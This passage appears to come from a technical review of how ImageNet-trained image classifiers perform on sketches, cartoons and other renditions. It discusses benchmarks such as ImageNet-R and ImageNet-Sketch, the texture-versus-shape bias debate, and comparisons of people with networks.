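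A gain of one point is smaller than the difference between two ordinary AlexNets. *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020) reports 10.3% accuracy for an AlexNet trained from scratch with no special method. Passing the training photographs through small filters with random weights, which scrambles fine texture and colour but keeps large shapes, raised this to 18.1%. Training on photographs repainted in the styles of artworks worked about as well, at 17.6%.

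Newer networks do better but still misclassify most sketches. The results page for the collection, *ImageNet Sketch*, lists two versions of ResNet-50, both trained to rely less on texture. The one with a smoothing filter that preserves strong edges got 24.5% of the sketches right, and the one that uses altered training pictures got 30.9%. An ordinary ResNet-50 would probably get no more than about a quarter right. Hendrycks and colleagues report that it gets 76.1% right on ImageNet photographs of the same 1,000 classes.

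### ImageNet-R

ImageNet-Sketch has only black-and-white pictures. To cover a wider range of styles, Hendrycks and colleagues collected 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, mainly from Flickr. They searched for a class name together with a style, such as "lighthouse cartoon". The styles included painting, graffiti, embroidery, origami, tattoo, sculpture, plush object and video game. Paid annotators picked out the pictures that showed a rendition of the class, and graduate students then checked that each picture had exactly one correct label.

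They chose classes that people often draw or make models of, so they included strawberries but not radiators. They also wanted a network's errors to be serious, and didn't want annotators to have to tell a drawn Norwich terrier from a drawn Norfolk terrier. Of the 200 classes, 112 are animals, including 31 dog breeds. Horses, elephants and giraffes, three of the four animal classes in PACS, are missing.

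ImageNet-R also includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so results on the two sets are not independent. When Hendrycks and colleagues reused those drawings, they left out mirrored duplicates, completely black images and the whole "pirate ship" class, which had been collected incorrectly. The original ImageNet-Sketch still contains these faults.

Many pictures in ImageNet-R are photographs of three-dimensional objects. A plush tiger has real shading and a real shadow, and an embroidered dog has the texture of thread. Accuracy on ImageNet-R therefore combines accuracy on drawings with accuracy on unusual objects.

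An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 36.1% of the renditions correctly, compared with 92.1% of ImageNet photographs from the same 200 classes. This 56-point drop is the clearest measurement so far of how much accuracy an ImageNet network loses on renditions, because it compares the same network on both sets of images, unlike the PACS tests that left one style out.

That comparison would be unfair if the collectors of ImageNet-R kept only pictures that ResNet-50 misclassified. Hendrycks and colleagues describe no such step, and a ResNet-50 could hardly get 36.1% on a set built that way. The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a software library for neural networks, does describe ImageNet-R this way, probably through confusion with ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs chosen because ResNet-50 gets them wrong. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A is 2.2%.

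Such filtering would distort comparisons between networks. Suppose networks A and B each classify 36 of 100 cartoons correctly, and 26 of those are the same cartoons. If the collectors delete the 36 that A got right, A scores 0% on the remaining 64 and B scores 16% from its other ten correct answers, although the two were equally accurate on the full set. The filter would also raise the proportion of mislabeled pictures, since a network's answer to a mislabeled picture is nearly always marked wrong.

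### Scoring with only 200 classes

An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 classes, but ImageNet-R covers only 200 of them, so evaluations usually ignore the other 800. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023), for example, takes the most probable of the 200 covered classes as the prediction. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) applies the same restriction to the matching ImageNet photographs, which is necessary for a fair comparison.

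If *S* is the set of 200 classes, the new probability of class *k* is

$$p_k^{S} = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{z_j}} = \frac{p_k}{\sum_{j \in S} p_j}$$

where *p*ₖ is its probability under the full list. The rule can only raise accuracy. If the correct class has the highest logit of all 1,000, it also has the highest of the 200, so no right answer becomes wrong. But wrong answers can become right. Suppose a network gives a drawn husky a probability of 0.40 for safety pin, 0.30 for husky, 0.20 for the other 199 classes in *S* together, and 0.10 for everything else. With the full list, the answer is safety pin, at a confidence of 0.40. With the short list, it is husky, at 0.30/0.50 = 0.60.

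Safety pin, hook, stethoscope, nematode and mop are missing from ImageNet-R's 200 classes, so the rule removes the errors that were most common on the TU-Berlin sketches. A network that would mistake most drawn animals for safety pins in practice could still score fairly well on ImageNet-R.

Confidence can rise or fall. If the predicted class stays the same, its confidence cannot fall, because the formula divides its probability by a number no greater than 1. If the old prediction is outside *S*, confidence may fall sharply. For example, if a network assigns 0.90 to safety pin, 0.04 to husky and 0.04 to the rest of *S* combined, the prediction changes from safety pin at 0.90 to husky at 0.50. Accuracy changes too, so the rule may make a network look better or worse calibrated, and calibration figures from the two ways of scoring aren't comparable.

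ImageNet-Sketch has 1,000 classes, many more than ImageNet-R, so it includes more similar animals that a classifier can confuse. The lower accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch (roughly 25%, compared with 36.1% on ImageNet-R) therefore doesn't show that sketches are the harder style.

### Larger networks and altered training pictures

Hendrycks and colleagues used ImageNet-R to compare several ways of improving networks' accuracy on unfamiliar pictures. The table shows their error rates converted to accuracies. ResNet-152 is a deeper version of ResNet-50, and ResNeXt-101 is a related, larger network.

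| Network and training | Photographs, 200 classes | ImageNet-R | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 92.1% | 36.1% | 56.0 |
| with pretraining on the larger ImageNet | 93.0% | 37.2% | 55.8 |
| with self-attention layers | 93.0% | 36.8% | 56.2 |
| with adversarial training | 74.9% | 31.4% | 43.5 |
| with style transfer | 91.1% | 41.5% | 49.6 |
| with AugMix | 92.9% | 41.1% | 51.8 |
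| with DeepAugment | 92.5% | 42.2% | 50.3 |
| with DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0% | 46.8% | 45.2 |
| ResNet-152, ordinary | 93.2% | 41.3% | 51.9 |
| ResNeXt-101, ordinary | 93.8% | 42.5% | 51.3 |
| ResNeXt-101 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 93.9% | 52.1% | 41.8 |

Larger networks gained about five or six points on renditions but only one or two on photographs, where there was little room to improve. Pretraining on the larger ImageNet, which has ten times as many labelled pictures, added about one point. This weakens the suggestion that such pretraining explains why ViT-Small did so much better than ResNet-18 on PACS, although the result for one kind of network may not hold for another.

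Adversarial training, which trains a network on photographs with tiny changes designed to cause errors, shrank the gap in accuracy between photographs and renditions by 12.5 points. Accuracy fell on both, but it fell further on photographs, so the difference column alone is not enough to judge a method.

Training ResNet-50 on altered pictures helped more than any other change to it. Style transfer repaints photographs in the styles of artworks, which exposes the network to some of the visual features of paintings during training. AugMix randomly combines simple operations, such as shifting a picture or reducing its number of colour levels. Having fewer colour levels turns gradual shading into flat patches, which makes a photographed dog look slightly more like a cartoon one.

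DeepAugment randomly damages the weights of a network that outputs images, then passes each photograph through it. With DeepAugment and AugMix together, ResNet-50's accuracy rose 10.7 points on renditions and stayed almost the same on photographs, so its effective robustness improved.

A variant of DeepAugment uses an untrained image-to-image network with random weights. ResNet-50 trained with this variant got 42.4% accuracy on ImageNet-R, as good as with the original version. The random network had never processed a painting or a cartoon, so the gain can't have come from copying their style. Hendrycks and colleagues take results like these as support for the texture bias hypothesis, since the distortions disrupt natural texture but leave the object recognisable.

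Their other tests fit that reading. When a ResNet-50 trained on North American shopfronts classified French ones, its error rate rose from about 27% to 57%. AugMix lowered this by only one point, and DeepAugment made it slightly worse. Training on altered pictures therefore helps when surface texture changes, but not with every unfamiliar photograph. The alterations change colour, contrast and fine edges along with texture, and it is unclear from the accuracy figures which of these matters most.

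### Transformers and the background

Newer ImageNet transformers still have trouble with these test sets. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) attributes this partly to reliance on backgrounds. The paper maps how much each part of a picture contributed to the model's answer. When ViT-B classified a picture of a bird, the background often had higher values on the map than the beak and wings.

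To correct this, Elisha and colleagues had a language model list features of each class, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird, and used another program to find those features in photographs. Further training on only 1,500 photographs, three from each of 500 classes, then made the classifiers rely more on these regions and less on everything else. They report better results with three transformers on five difficult test sets, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and the improvement extended to classes outside the 500.

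Correcting how the networks use backgrounds in photographs thus seems to help with drawings too, even though the extra training included no drawings. One of the networks, DINOv2, was first trained on pictures from the web, so its results are not evidence about training on ImageNet alone.

The method may worsen calibration. To keep the network from losing accuracy, the training also rewards it for assigning more probability to the class it already predicts, whether or not that class is right. Accuracy on sketches could then rise while confidence rises even more.

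### Cartoons, sketches and kinds of animal

ImageNet-R comes with labels for 15 types of rendition. *Beyond calibration* (2022) sorts predictions into 15 bins by confidence and, within each bin, compares the accuracy for each type with the accuracy for all types together. At equal confidence, accuracy was above average for general art, sketches and "deviant art" (also the name of an art-sharing website), and below average for cartoons, embroidery and tattoos.

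If a network classifies a sketched tiger and a cartoon tiger with a confidence of 0.8 each, it is more likely to be right about the sketch. A single confidence correction fitted to all renditions together would leave confidence too high for cartoons relative to sketches. This doesn't show that raw accuracy is lower on cartoons, because a network may be more confident on one type than the other.

Hendrycks et al. and Wang et al. report accuracy for whole test sets, so it is hard to tell which animals are easiest to recognize in drawings. A drawn zebra, which keeps its stripes, may or may not be easier than a drawn dog. Dog breeds are probably among the hardest classes. ImageNet-R leaves out the Norwich and Norfolk terriers but has separate classes for toy and standard poodles, which differ mainly in size, so a cartoon poodle with nothing beside it for scale could be either.

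### Other differences between the test sets

As in PACS, the drawings and photographs are unpaired, so they can differ in more than style. A photographed dog may be lying half hidden on a sofa, while a drawn one usually stands in full view on white paper. Artists can also choose a typical pose, and search engines favour pictures that clearly match the query. These differences may make the drawings easier to classify, in which case the effect of style alone is larger than the measured drop. But the lack of a background could hurt a network that uses backgrounds as a cue.

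Accuracy can fall on newly collected images even when their style is unchanged. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an earlier project that collected new ImageNet photographs using the original procedure. A wide range of networks scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs. A later analysis estimated that only 3.6 points of that drop remained after correcting for biases in how the new set was built. Similar causes may explain some of the 56-point drop on ImageNet-R, but probably not most of it.

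Mislabeled images and ambiguous drawings also add to the network's measured error rate. Checking by hand removes many of them, but an annotator who searched for "sketch of a whippet" may accept a drawing that could equally be of an Italian greyhound. Annotators can also miss an ordinary photograph, which makes the test slightly easier.

One result roughly limits how many errors on ImageNet-R can be explained by bad labels and unrecognisable drawings. A ResNeXt-101 pretrained on about a billion Instagram pictures classified 75.8% of the test set correctly. Apart from a few lucky guesses, then, at least three quarters of the test pictures are clear enough, and labelled well enough, for some network to match the label. The result doesn't measure how well photo-trained networks generalise, because many of the Instagram pictures were probably renditions. ResNet-50 got 63.9% of the test set wrong.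 Even if that includes every picture the Instagram network got wrong, ResNet-50 must have misclassified at least about 40% of the test set that the Instagram network got right.

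## Photographs turned into cartoons and drawings

Converting photographs into drawings by computer allows a paired test, because each drawing has the same object, pose, background and label as its photograph. If a network is less accurate on the drawings, the conversion is the cause.

Pairing each photograph with its cartoon version also gives a minimum for the share of pictures that a network classifies correctly as photographs but incorrectly as cartoons. If the network classifies a share *A* of the photographs and a share *B* of the cartoons correctly, this share is at least *A* − *B*. It is larger than *A* − *B* if the network also got some cartoons right after getting the photographs wrong.

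### ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing

In *ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing*, Salvador and Oberman (2022) converted ImageNet photographs into cartoons and drawings because collecting real drawings for 1,000 classes is slow and expensive. For ImageNet-Cartoon, they used a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to turn photographs into cartoons while a second, trained against it, learns to distinguish the results from real cartoons. For ImageNet-Drawing, they used simple image processing that combines sketched lines with pencil shading to make coloured pencil drawings.

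Salvador and Oberman then tested eight networks that had already trained on ImageNet.

| Network | Photographs | ImageNet-Cartoon | ImageNet-Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 39.1% | 15.5% |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 49.6% | 20.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 54.0% | 23.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 57.1% | 27.6% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 78.5% | 57.9% | 27.1% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.3% | 62.4% | 31.8% |
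| ConvNeXt-S | 83.3% | 69.0% | 44.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.1% | 69.0% | 46.9% |

ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 22 percentage points on the cartoons and 52 on the pencil drawings. For at least 52% of the pictures, therefore, the network classified the photograph correctly and the drawing incorrectly. A change in appearance can evidently remove most of a network's accuracy even when the animal, its pose and the background stay the same.

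It is less clear which part of the change hurts performance. The cartoon conversion probably smooths fur and grass into flat patches, while the pencil conversion probably covers everything with fine strokes. The networks may have more trouble with added texture than with missing texture. But the two conversions also differ in their lines and shading, and comparing the overall results can't separate these effects.

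Accuracy on photographs only roughly predicts accuracy on the converted pictures. VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 are almost equally accurate on photographs, but DenseNet-121 is about seven points better on both converted sets. ViT-B/16, a transformer, loses the least accuracy, 12 points on cartoons and 34 on drawings. Newer networks usually train on more heavily altered pictures than older ones did, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the architecture.

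### Why a filtered photograph is easier than an artist's cartoon

A program that converts a photograph of a dog into a cartoon keeps the dog's proportions and all the parts visible in the photograph, whereas a cartoonist can change the proportions, draw the eyes as dots and leave out two of the legs. Similarly, Lin, van Zuijlen and colleagues caution in *What Can Style Transfer and Paintings Do For Model Robustness?* that a photograph in the style of a painting is not quite the same as a painting by an artist.

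ResNet-50 was 54.0% accurate on ImageNet-Cartoon, with 1,000 classes to choose from, but only 36.1% accurate on ImageNet-R, with 200. This comparison is rough because ImageNet-R also contains sketches, sculptures and toys. ImageNet-Cartoon's converted photographs can also be harder than artists' cartoons in one respect, because some show small, half-hidden animals in cluttered scenes that few artists would choose to draw. On balance, ImageNet-Cartoon probably overstates how well a network would do on artists' cartoons.

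### Silhouettes, edges and a cat with an elephant's skin

Converted photographs can also help show which cues a network uses. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. All four are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which pass small grids of weights over a picture.

The researchers collected 160 colour photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories, including five animals (bear, bird, cat, dog and elephant). They kept only photographs that all four networks classified correctly, and made three more versions of each: a greyscale picture, a black silhouette and a drawing of its edges. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then a noise pattern to limit further visual processing, and then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons.

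Removing colour barely changed the accuracy of people or networks. On silhouettes, the networks were much less accurate than people, and on edge drawings the gap was even wider. Reliance on texture would explain these results. But Geirhos and colleagues pointed out that the networks had never trained on anything like an edge drawing, and might do badly on any pictures so unlike their training data. Results on real sketches could also have either explanation.

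To get around it, the researchers made *cue-conflict images*, which look more like natural photographs but combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another. They used a technique called style transfer. Let Φ stand for a trained network's responses to a picture, and let *G* record how strongly each pair of responses occurs together, added up over all positions in the picture. In simplified form, style transfer adjusts a new picture *x* to minimise

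$$\lVert \Phi(x) - \Phi(c) \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert G(x) - G(s) \rVert^2$$

where *c* is the picture that supplies the content, *s* is the one that supplies the style, and λ sets the balance between them. Because *G* adds up responses over all positions, it captures the wrinkles in an elephant's skin but not where they are. The new picture can therefore have the skin without the elephant's outline.

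ResNet-50 classified an ordinary photograph of a cat as a tabby, with a confidence of 0.71. Most people would still see a cat in an altered version that gave the animal an elephant's skin, but ResNet-50 classified it as an Indian elephant, with a confidence of 0.64. It assigned nearly all the remaining probability to the indri (a lemur) and the black swan.

The full test had 1,280 such pictures. The usual summary of the results is the *shape bias*, expressed as a percentage:

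$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{answers matching the shape}}{\text{answers matching the shape or the texture}}$$

Shape bias is the percentage of answers that matched the shape, out of those that matched either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. These percentages exclude the many answers that matched neither. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested their own ResNet-50 on the same pictures. It chose the shape for 11.7% of them and the texture for 48.4%, so its shape bias was 19.5%, with the other 40% of its answers excluded.

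Geirhos and colleagues found that people told to go by shape answered almost exactly like those given neutral instructions, and that people told to go by texture still often chose the shape. The texture preference also appeared in a network trained on Open Images, another large collection of photographs. It was weaker when the researchers filled an object's silhouette with another object's texture, so its size depends partly on how the pictures are made.

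### Training on Stylized-ImageNet

The same researchers then tried to change the preference. They gave every ImageNet photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting, from a collection of 79,434, and named the result *Stylized-ImageNet*. With so many pictures, they needed a faster form of style transfer. For each type of response in the network, it replaces the photograph's mean μ and spread σ with the painting's:

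$$\sigma(s)\,\frac{\Phi(c) - \mu(c)}{\sigma(c)} + \mu(s)$$

Another network turns the adjusted responses back into a picture. One dog might end up with thick brushstrokes for fur and the next with flat blocks of blue. Both are still labeled "dog", so texture no longer helps much in predicting the label.

Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. Geirhos and colleagues also measured top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the model's five most probable. A ResNet-50 trained only on photographs scored 92.9% on photographs but 16.4% on stylised pictures. The one trained on stylised pictures scored 79.0% on stylised pictures and 82.6% on photographs, but its starting weights had already been trained on ImageNet photographs.

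A further test used networks that can only combine evidence from small patches of a picture. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, such a network reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy on photographs, but only 10.0% when trained and tested on stylised pictures. Small patches of a photograph evidently contain a lot of information about its class, even though they are usually too small to show a whole ear or leg, so a network trained on photographs has little need to learn overall shape.

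ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy on photographs was 76.1% when it was trained on photographs and 60.2% when it was trained only on stylised pictures. Training it on both kinds and then again on photographs gave 76.7%.

ResNet-50 gained only about five points on the real renditions in ImageNet-R. Some of that gain may come from exposure to the colours and brushwork of paintings rather than from greater reliance on shape.

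### Restyling photographs to match real cartoons

Random styles are meant to prepare a network for any style. Jackson (2019), in *Style Augmentation*, argues that they can improve accuracy on every possible target domain in advance, though perhaps not as much as adapting to one known target. Thomas and Kovashka (2018), in *Artistic Object Recognition by Unsupervised Style Adaptation*, adapted to a known target by giving labelled photographs the style of the cartoons or sketches they wanted to classify. They used no labels for the drawings, but their method was still domain adaptation because training used pictures from the target domain.

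One version of the method sorts the drawings into ten groups by style, picks the most typical drawing from each group and restyles every photograph to match each of the ten. The other version uses the faster style transfer and restyles each photograph to match ten drawings chosen at random. In both versions, AlexNet trains on the original and restyled photographs together, with a penalty if its features can be used to tell the two apart. The originals and the restyled copies show the same animals in the same poses, so the penalty should mainly discourage features that depend on style.

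PACS has few cartoons, so Thomas and Kovashka collected another 5,047 from Google Images. These cartoons show ten animals: bears, birds, cats, cows, dogs, elephants, giraffes, horses, sheep and zebras. The training photographs for these tests came from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and each was cropped to one animal. The table includes the strongest of the older methods Thomas and Kovashka tested, which trains linked classifiers for photographs and drawings without restyling any images.

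| Training of AlexNet | PACS cartoons | PACS sketches | Animal cartoons | Animal sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 27.6% | 32.8% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
| Older adaptation method | 66.8% | 41.7% | 42.5% | 49.7% |
| Restyling, ten typical drawings | 48.5% | 65.3% | 40.6% | 62.5% |
| Restyling, random drawings | 48.0% | 68.9% | 46.4% | 50.1% |
| Labelled drawings | 92.7% | 92.1% | 74.1% | 91.7% |

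On the animal cartoons, the better version of restyling closed almost half the gap between training on photographs and training on labelled cartoons. Restyling photographs towards ten randomly chosen cartoons raised accuracy from 22.2% to 29.9%. Adding the penalty raised it to 38.4%, and using typical cartoons instead of random ones raised it to 40.6%. Restyling alone therefore helps a network classify real cartoons, but most of the errors remain.

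On PACS cartoons, the older method without restyling scored 18 points higher than restyling. Thomas and Kovashka acknowledge that their method can't handle the greatly exaggerated shapes in some cartoons and sketches. Style transfer would give a photographed elephant the colours and outlines of a cartoon, but its ears would stay the same size. *Geometric and Textural Augmentation for Domain Gap Reduction* (Liu, 2022) addresses this by altering the geometry of training pictures as well as their texture.

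The gains on PACS may also be overstated. The starting accuracy of 27.6% on cartoons is well below the 37.3% and 42.7% that other researchers report for AlexNet after plain training on PACS photographs. Restyling would have gained six points rather than 21 if the starting accuracy had been 42.7%.

### Where the texture bias comes from

Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 directly on pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, and found that both could learn to classify by shape about as easily as by texture. They concluded that the bias toward texture comes mainly from ImageNet training. One possible reason they considered is that ImageNet has many similarly shaped dog breeds, which a network has to tell apart by their coats.

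The way researchers prepared the photographs affected shape bias more than the architecture or the training objective did. During training, researchers usually crop each photograph at random, sometimes to as little as 8% of its area. A crop that small from a photograph of a dog may show only fur, but it is still labelled "dog". When Hermann and colleagues always cropped from the centre, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. Replacing its convolutions with self-attention, which relates different parts of a picture to one another, had little effect on the bias.

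They then trained ResNet-50 on photographs, using no paintings, and added colour distortion, blur and noise one at a time. They also tested each network on the real sketches in ImageNet-Sketch.

| Changes to training, added in turn | Shape bias | Photographs | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary random crops) | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
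| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Colour distortion, blur and noise more often | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Longer training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

Most of the improvement on sketches came with the first change, colour distortion, which added 5.7 points while raising shape bias by only 6.3. The remaining changes raised shape bias by another 36 points but added only 2.4 points on sketches. Hermann and colleagues present these results as evidence that networks with a stronger shape bias do better on sketches. However, ImageNet-Sketch is entirely black and white, so a network that had learned to depend less on colour would do better on it whether or not it used shape.

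A network may also contain information about shape that has little effect on its answers. Hermann and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal responses of ordinary ImageNet networks to cue-conflict images. Using AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the classifiers identified the shape category 77.9% of the time and the texture category 65.6% of the time. Shape information decreased in later layers. A network may therefore already contain some of the information it needs to recognise a drawn cat, although cue-conflict images are very different from cartoons.

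### Whether shape bias makes networks robust

Geirhos and colleagues found that training on photographs and stylised pictures together made ResNet-50 more accurate on photographs with added noise, blur or simulated weather. They attributed this to the network's stronger shape bias. That explanation does not fit easily with another of their results, in which the network trained only on stylised pictures had a shape bias of 81% but did slightly worse than the ordinary network on the same benchmark.

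To separate the two effects, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, trained a ResNet-18 on edge maps, using 20 ImageNet classes. The networks trained on edge maps or stylised photographs started with only those images, and the researchers added ordinary photographs in a second stage. A network trained only on photographs gave the shape's class for 63 of 400 cue-conflict images, compared with 144 for one also trained on stylised photographs and 155 for one also trained on edge maps.

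Training on stylised photographs made a network considerably more robust to noise and blur, but training on edge maps brought no consistent improvement. If shape bias caused robustness, the network trained on edge maps should have done at least as well as the one trained on stylised photographs. The most robust network was trained on stylised edge maps blended with the original photographs. This blending restored much of the texture and sharply reduced the shape bias. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylised training works by exposing a network to more varied pictures, and that shape bias is a by-product.

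Their argument is convincing for noise and blur, but it doesn't transfer directly to drawings. In experiments by Efthymiadis and colleagues, training with edge maps greatly improved AlexNet's accuracy on PACS sketches. Edge maps look like sketches but not like blurred photographs, which may be enough to explain both results. If so, resemblance between the training and test pictures matters more than any general preference for shape.

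### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the cue-conflict test. The texture pictures also contain colour and pieces of shape. An image of many small clocks, for example, contains many clock outlines. Style transfer also spreads the texture over the background, so the picture contains more texture than shape. The people in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

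Burgert and colleagues object more broadly that a preference between conflicting cues doesn't show how much a network needs either of them. A network might classify a hybrid image by its elephant skin and still recognise most ordinary elephants after their skin has been smoothed. To measure this need, they removed one cue at a time from 800 photographs in the same 16 categories. They cut each photograph into nine pieces and shuffled them to disrupt overall shape, and used 36 pieces to disrupt local shape, such as an ear or a paw. To reduce texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces and keeps strong edges. Twenty people took the same test, with written category names in place of icons.

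The table gives accuracy as a share of each participant's or network's accuracy on the original photographs.

| | Nine pieces | 36 pieces | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

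The ordinary ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when local shape was broken up than when texture was smoothed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. Better training greatly reduced that dependence without changing the architecture. CLIP's results were closest to people's, but it was trained on captioned pictures, so they are weak evidence about networks trained only on ImageNet photographs.

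The alterations were not equally strong, which weakens this comparison. In the researchers' measurements, shuffling 36 pieces left about 18% of the shape information, while a smoothing filter nearly identical to the one in the comparison left about 52% of the texture. A filter that removed as much texture as the shuffling removed shape might have lowered accuracy much further. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods reduce each cue without eliminating it, and that shuffling adds artificial borders between the pieces. Their results show that an ordinary ResNet-50 needs more than texture, but they give weaker support for ranking local shape above texture.

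Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy after smoothing and 24% after shuffling. It depended unusually little on local shape to recognize zebras, presumably because their stripes survive the shuffling. It depended unusually heavily on texture for the Chesapeake Bay retriever, stingray, alligator and sidewinder rattlesnake. If the same cues matter in drawings, a cartoon zebra with its stripes should be easier for a network to recognize than a cartoon alligator without scales, but the researchers didn't test drawings.

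Much like a cartoon conversion, the smoothing filter flattens fur and keeps edges. ResNet-50 keeps 71% of its accuracy on ImageNet-Cartoon, between the 62% it kept on smoothed images when classifying into 1,000 classes and the 80% it kept with 16 categories. Losing fine texture could therefore account for much of the drop on converted cartoons, even if texture isn't the main cue.

ImageNet-Drawing is harder to reconcile with reliance on local shape. A pencil drawing made from a photograph of a dog keeps the ears, muzzle and paws in place, yet ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 76% on photographs to 24% on drawings. The pencil strokes may act like noise. The network may also have learned what an ear looks like in a photograph, with soft shading and fine hair, and respond much less to an ear outlined in pencil. Such a cue is partly shape and partly texture, so one side of the dispute could reasonably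 call it shape and the other texture.

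## People and classifiers shown the same drawings

Singer and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could name the drawings that a network gets wrong, using photographs, careful line drawings and looser sketches of 42 objects. People online typed a one-word name for each picture, without a list of options. They correctly named 97% of the photographs, 96% of the drawings and 90% of the sketches.

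VGG-16, which was trained on ImageNet photographs, was shown 42 pictures of each kind and correctly identified 79% of the photographs, 14% of the drawings (six) and 2% of the sketches (one). The drawings contain enough information to identify most of the objects, so their crudeness can't explain VGG-16's errors. But unlike VGG-16, the people had presumably been looking at drawings since childhood.

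### Styles that only people had met before

Researchers can test how much familiarity matters by adding pictures that are as strange to people as to networks. *Can Deep Neural Networks Rival Human Ability to Generalize* (Kubilius, Kar and colleagues, 2018), a paper for the conference on Cognitive Computational Neuroscience, used ten categories, including bear, elephant, dog, zebra and bird. The ordinary pictures were COCO photographs and synthetic scenes, each showing a computer model of an object, such as an elephant, in front of a random background. The paintings, sketches, cartoons and line drawings came from free online sources.

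They altered the ordinary pictures by cutting them into blocks and shuffling the blocks, blurring them, swirling them around the object, and reducing the object to a silhouette or to its convex hull, the shape of a rubber band stretched around it. They also made outlines, skeletons and mosaics from the synthetic scenes. Each set had 12 pictures per category.

Viewers saw each picture for a tenth of a second and then chose between two names, so guessing would be right half the time. About ten people responded to each picture. The researchers tested two ImageNet networks, ResNet-152 and PNASNet, which gave very similar results. They trained a simple classifier on each network's last internal features to recognize the ten categories, using only ordinary pictures, and converted its probabilities into the same two-way choices.

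Kubilius and colleagues plot the accuracies without listing exact figures. People's accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to close to chance, depending on the type of picture, and ResNet-152 generally followed the same pattern. It did about as well as people on most of the altered synthetic scenes, including the shuffled and swirled ones. It did as well or better on altered photographs, perhaps because it made more use of the background. People were more accurate on blurred pictures, mosaics and outlines.

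People did better than the network on sketches, cartoons and line drawings. On paintings, the network did worse than people when its classifier had trained only on synthetic scenes, but not when the training included photographs. Kubilius and colleagues suggest that paintings and photographs have fairly similar image statistics.

The pattern is consistent with people having an advantage on styles that only they have seen before, but it could also arise because the networks rely on photographic detail. A shuffled photograph of a bear still has patches of fur, while a line drawing has none. A network that relies on such detail would do well on the photograph and badly on the drawing, even if the people it was compared with had never seen a drawing.

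When Kubilius and colleagues trained the simple classifier on labelled examples of every style, it did as well as people or slightly better on all of them. The underlying network was the same, so its features already contained enough information to tell a cartoon elephant from a cartoon bear, but a classifier trained on ordinary pictures had not learned to use it.

Singer and colleagues compared which objects VGG-16 treated as alike in photographs with which it treated as alike in drawings. The two patterns grew more similar up to the middle layers and then diverged sharply. They did not diverge this way in a copy of VGG-16 with random weights, so training on photographs probably causes the divergence. A simple classifier trained on the later layers' responses to drawings could separate drawings of natural things from drawings of man-made ones, but one trained on responses to photographs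 did not reliably beat chance.

### Sketches, edge drawings and silhouettes in the laboratory

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) compared 90 people in a laboratory with 52 models on 17 sets of unusual pictures. The task offered 16 categories, which made it harder than choosing between two names. Seven people each classified 800 pictures from ImageNet-Sketch. For edge drawings and silhouettes, the researchers reused the 160 pictures of each kind from the 2018 texture experiments, along with ten people's answers.

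The researchers needed a rule for turning a network's probabilities for ImageNet's 1,000 classes into a choice among 16 categories. They averaged the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes in each category. Adding the probabilities would have favored "dog", which includes more than 100 breeds.

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) lists the accuracy of each of the ten people on the edge drawings and silhouettes, along with that of 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet.

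| | Edge drawings | Silhouettes |
|---|---|---|
| People, average | 87% | 75% |
| Least accurate person | 61% | 64% |
| Networks, average | 23% | 45% |
| Most accurate network | 38% | 56% |
| ResNet-50 | 14% | 54% |

The averages come from the individual scores. The paper's text gives 54% as the networks' average on silhouettes, but that is ResNet-50's score alone. Even the least accurate person did better than the best network on both kinds of picture.

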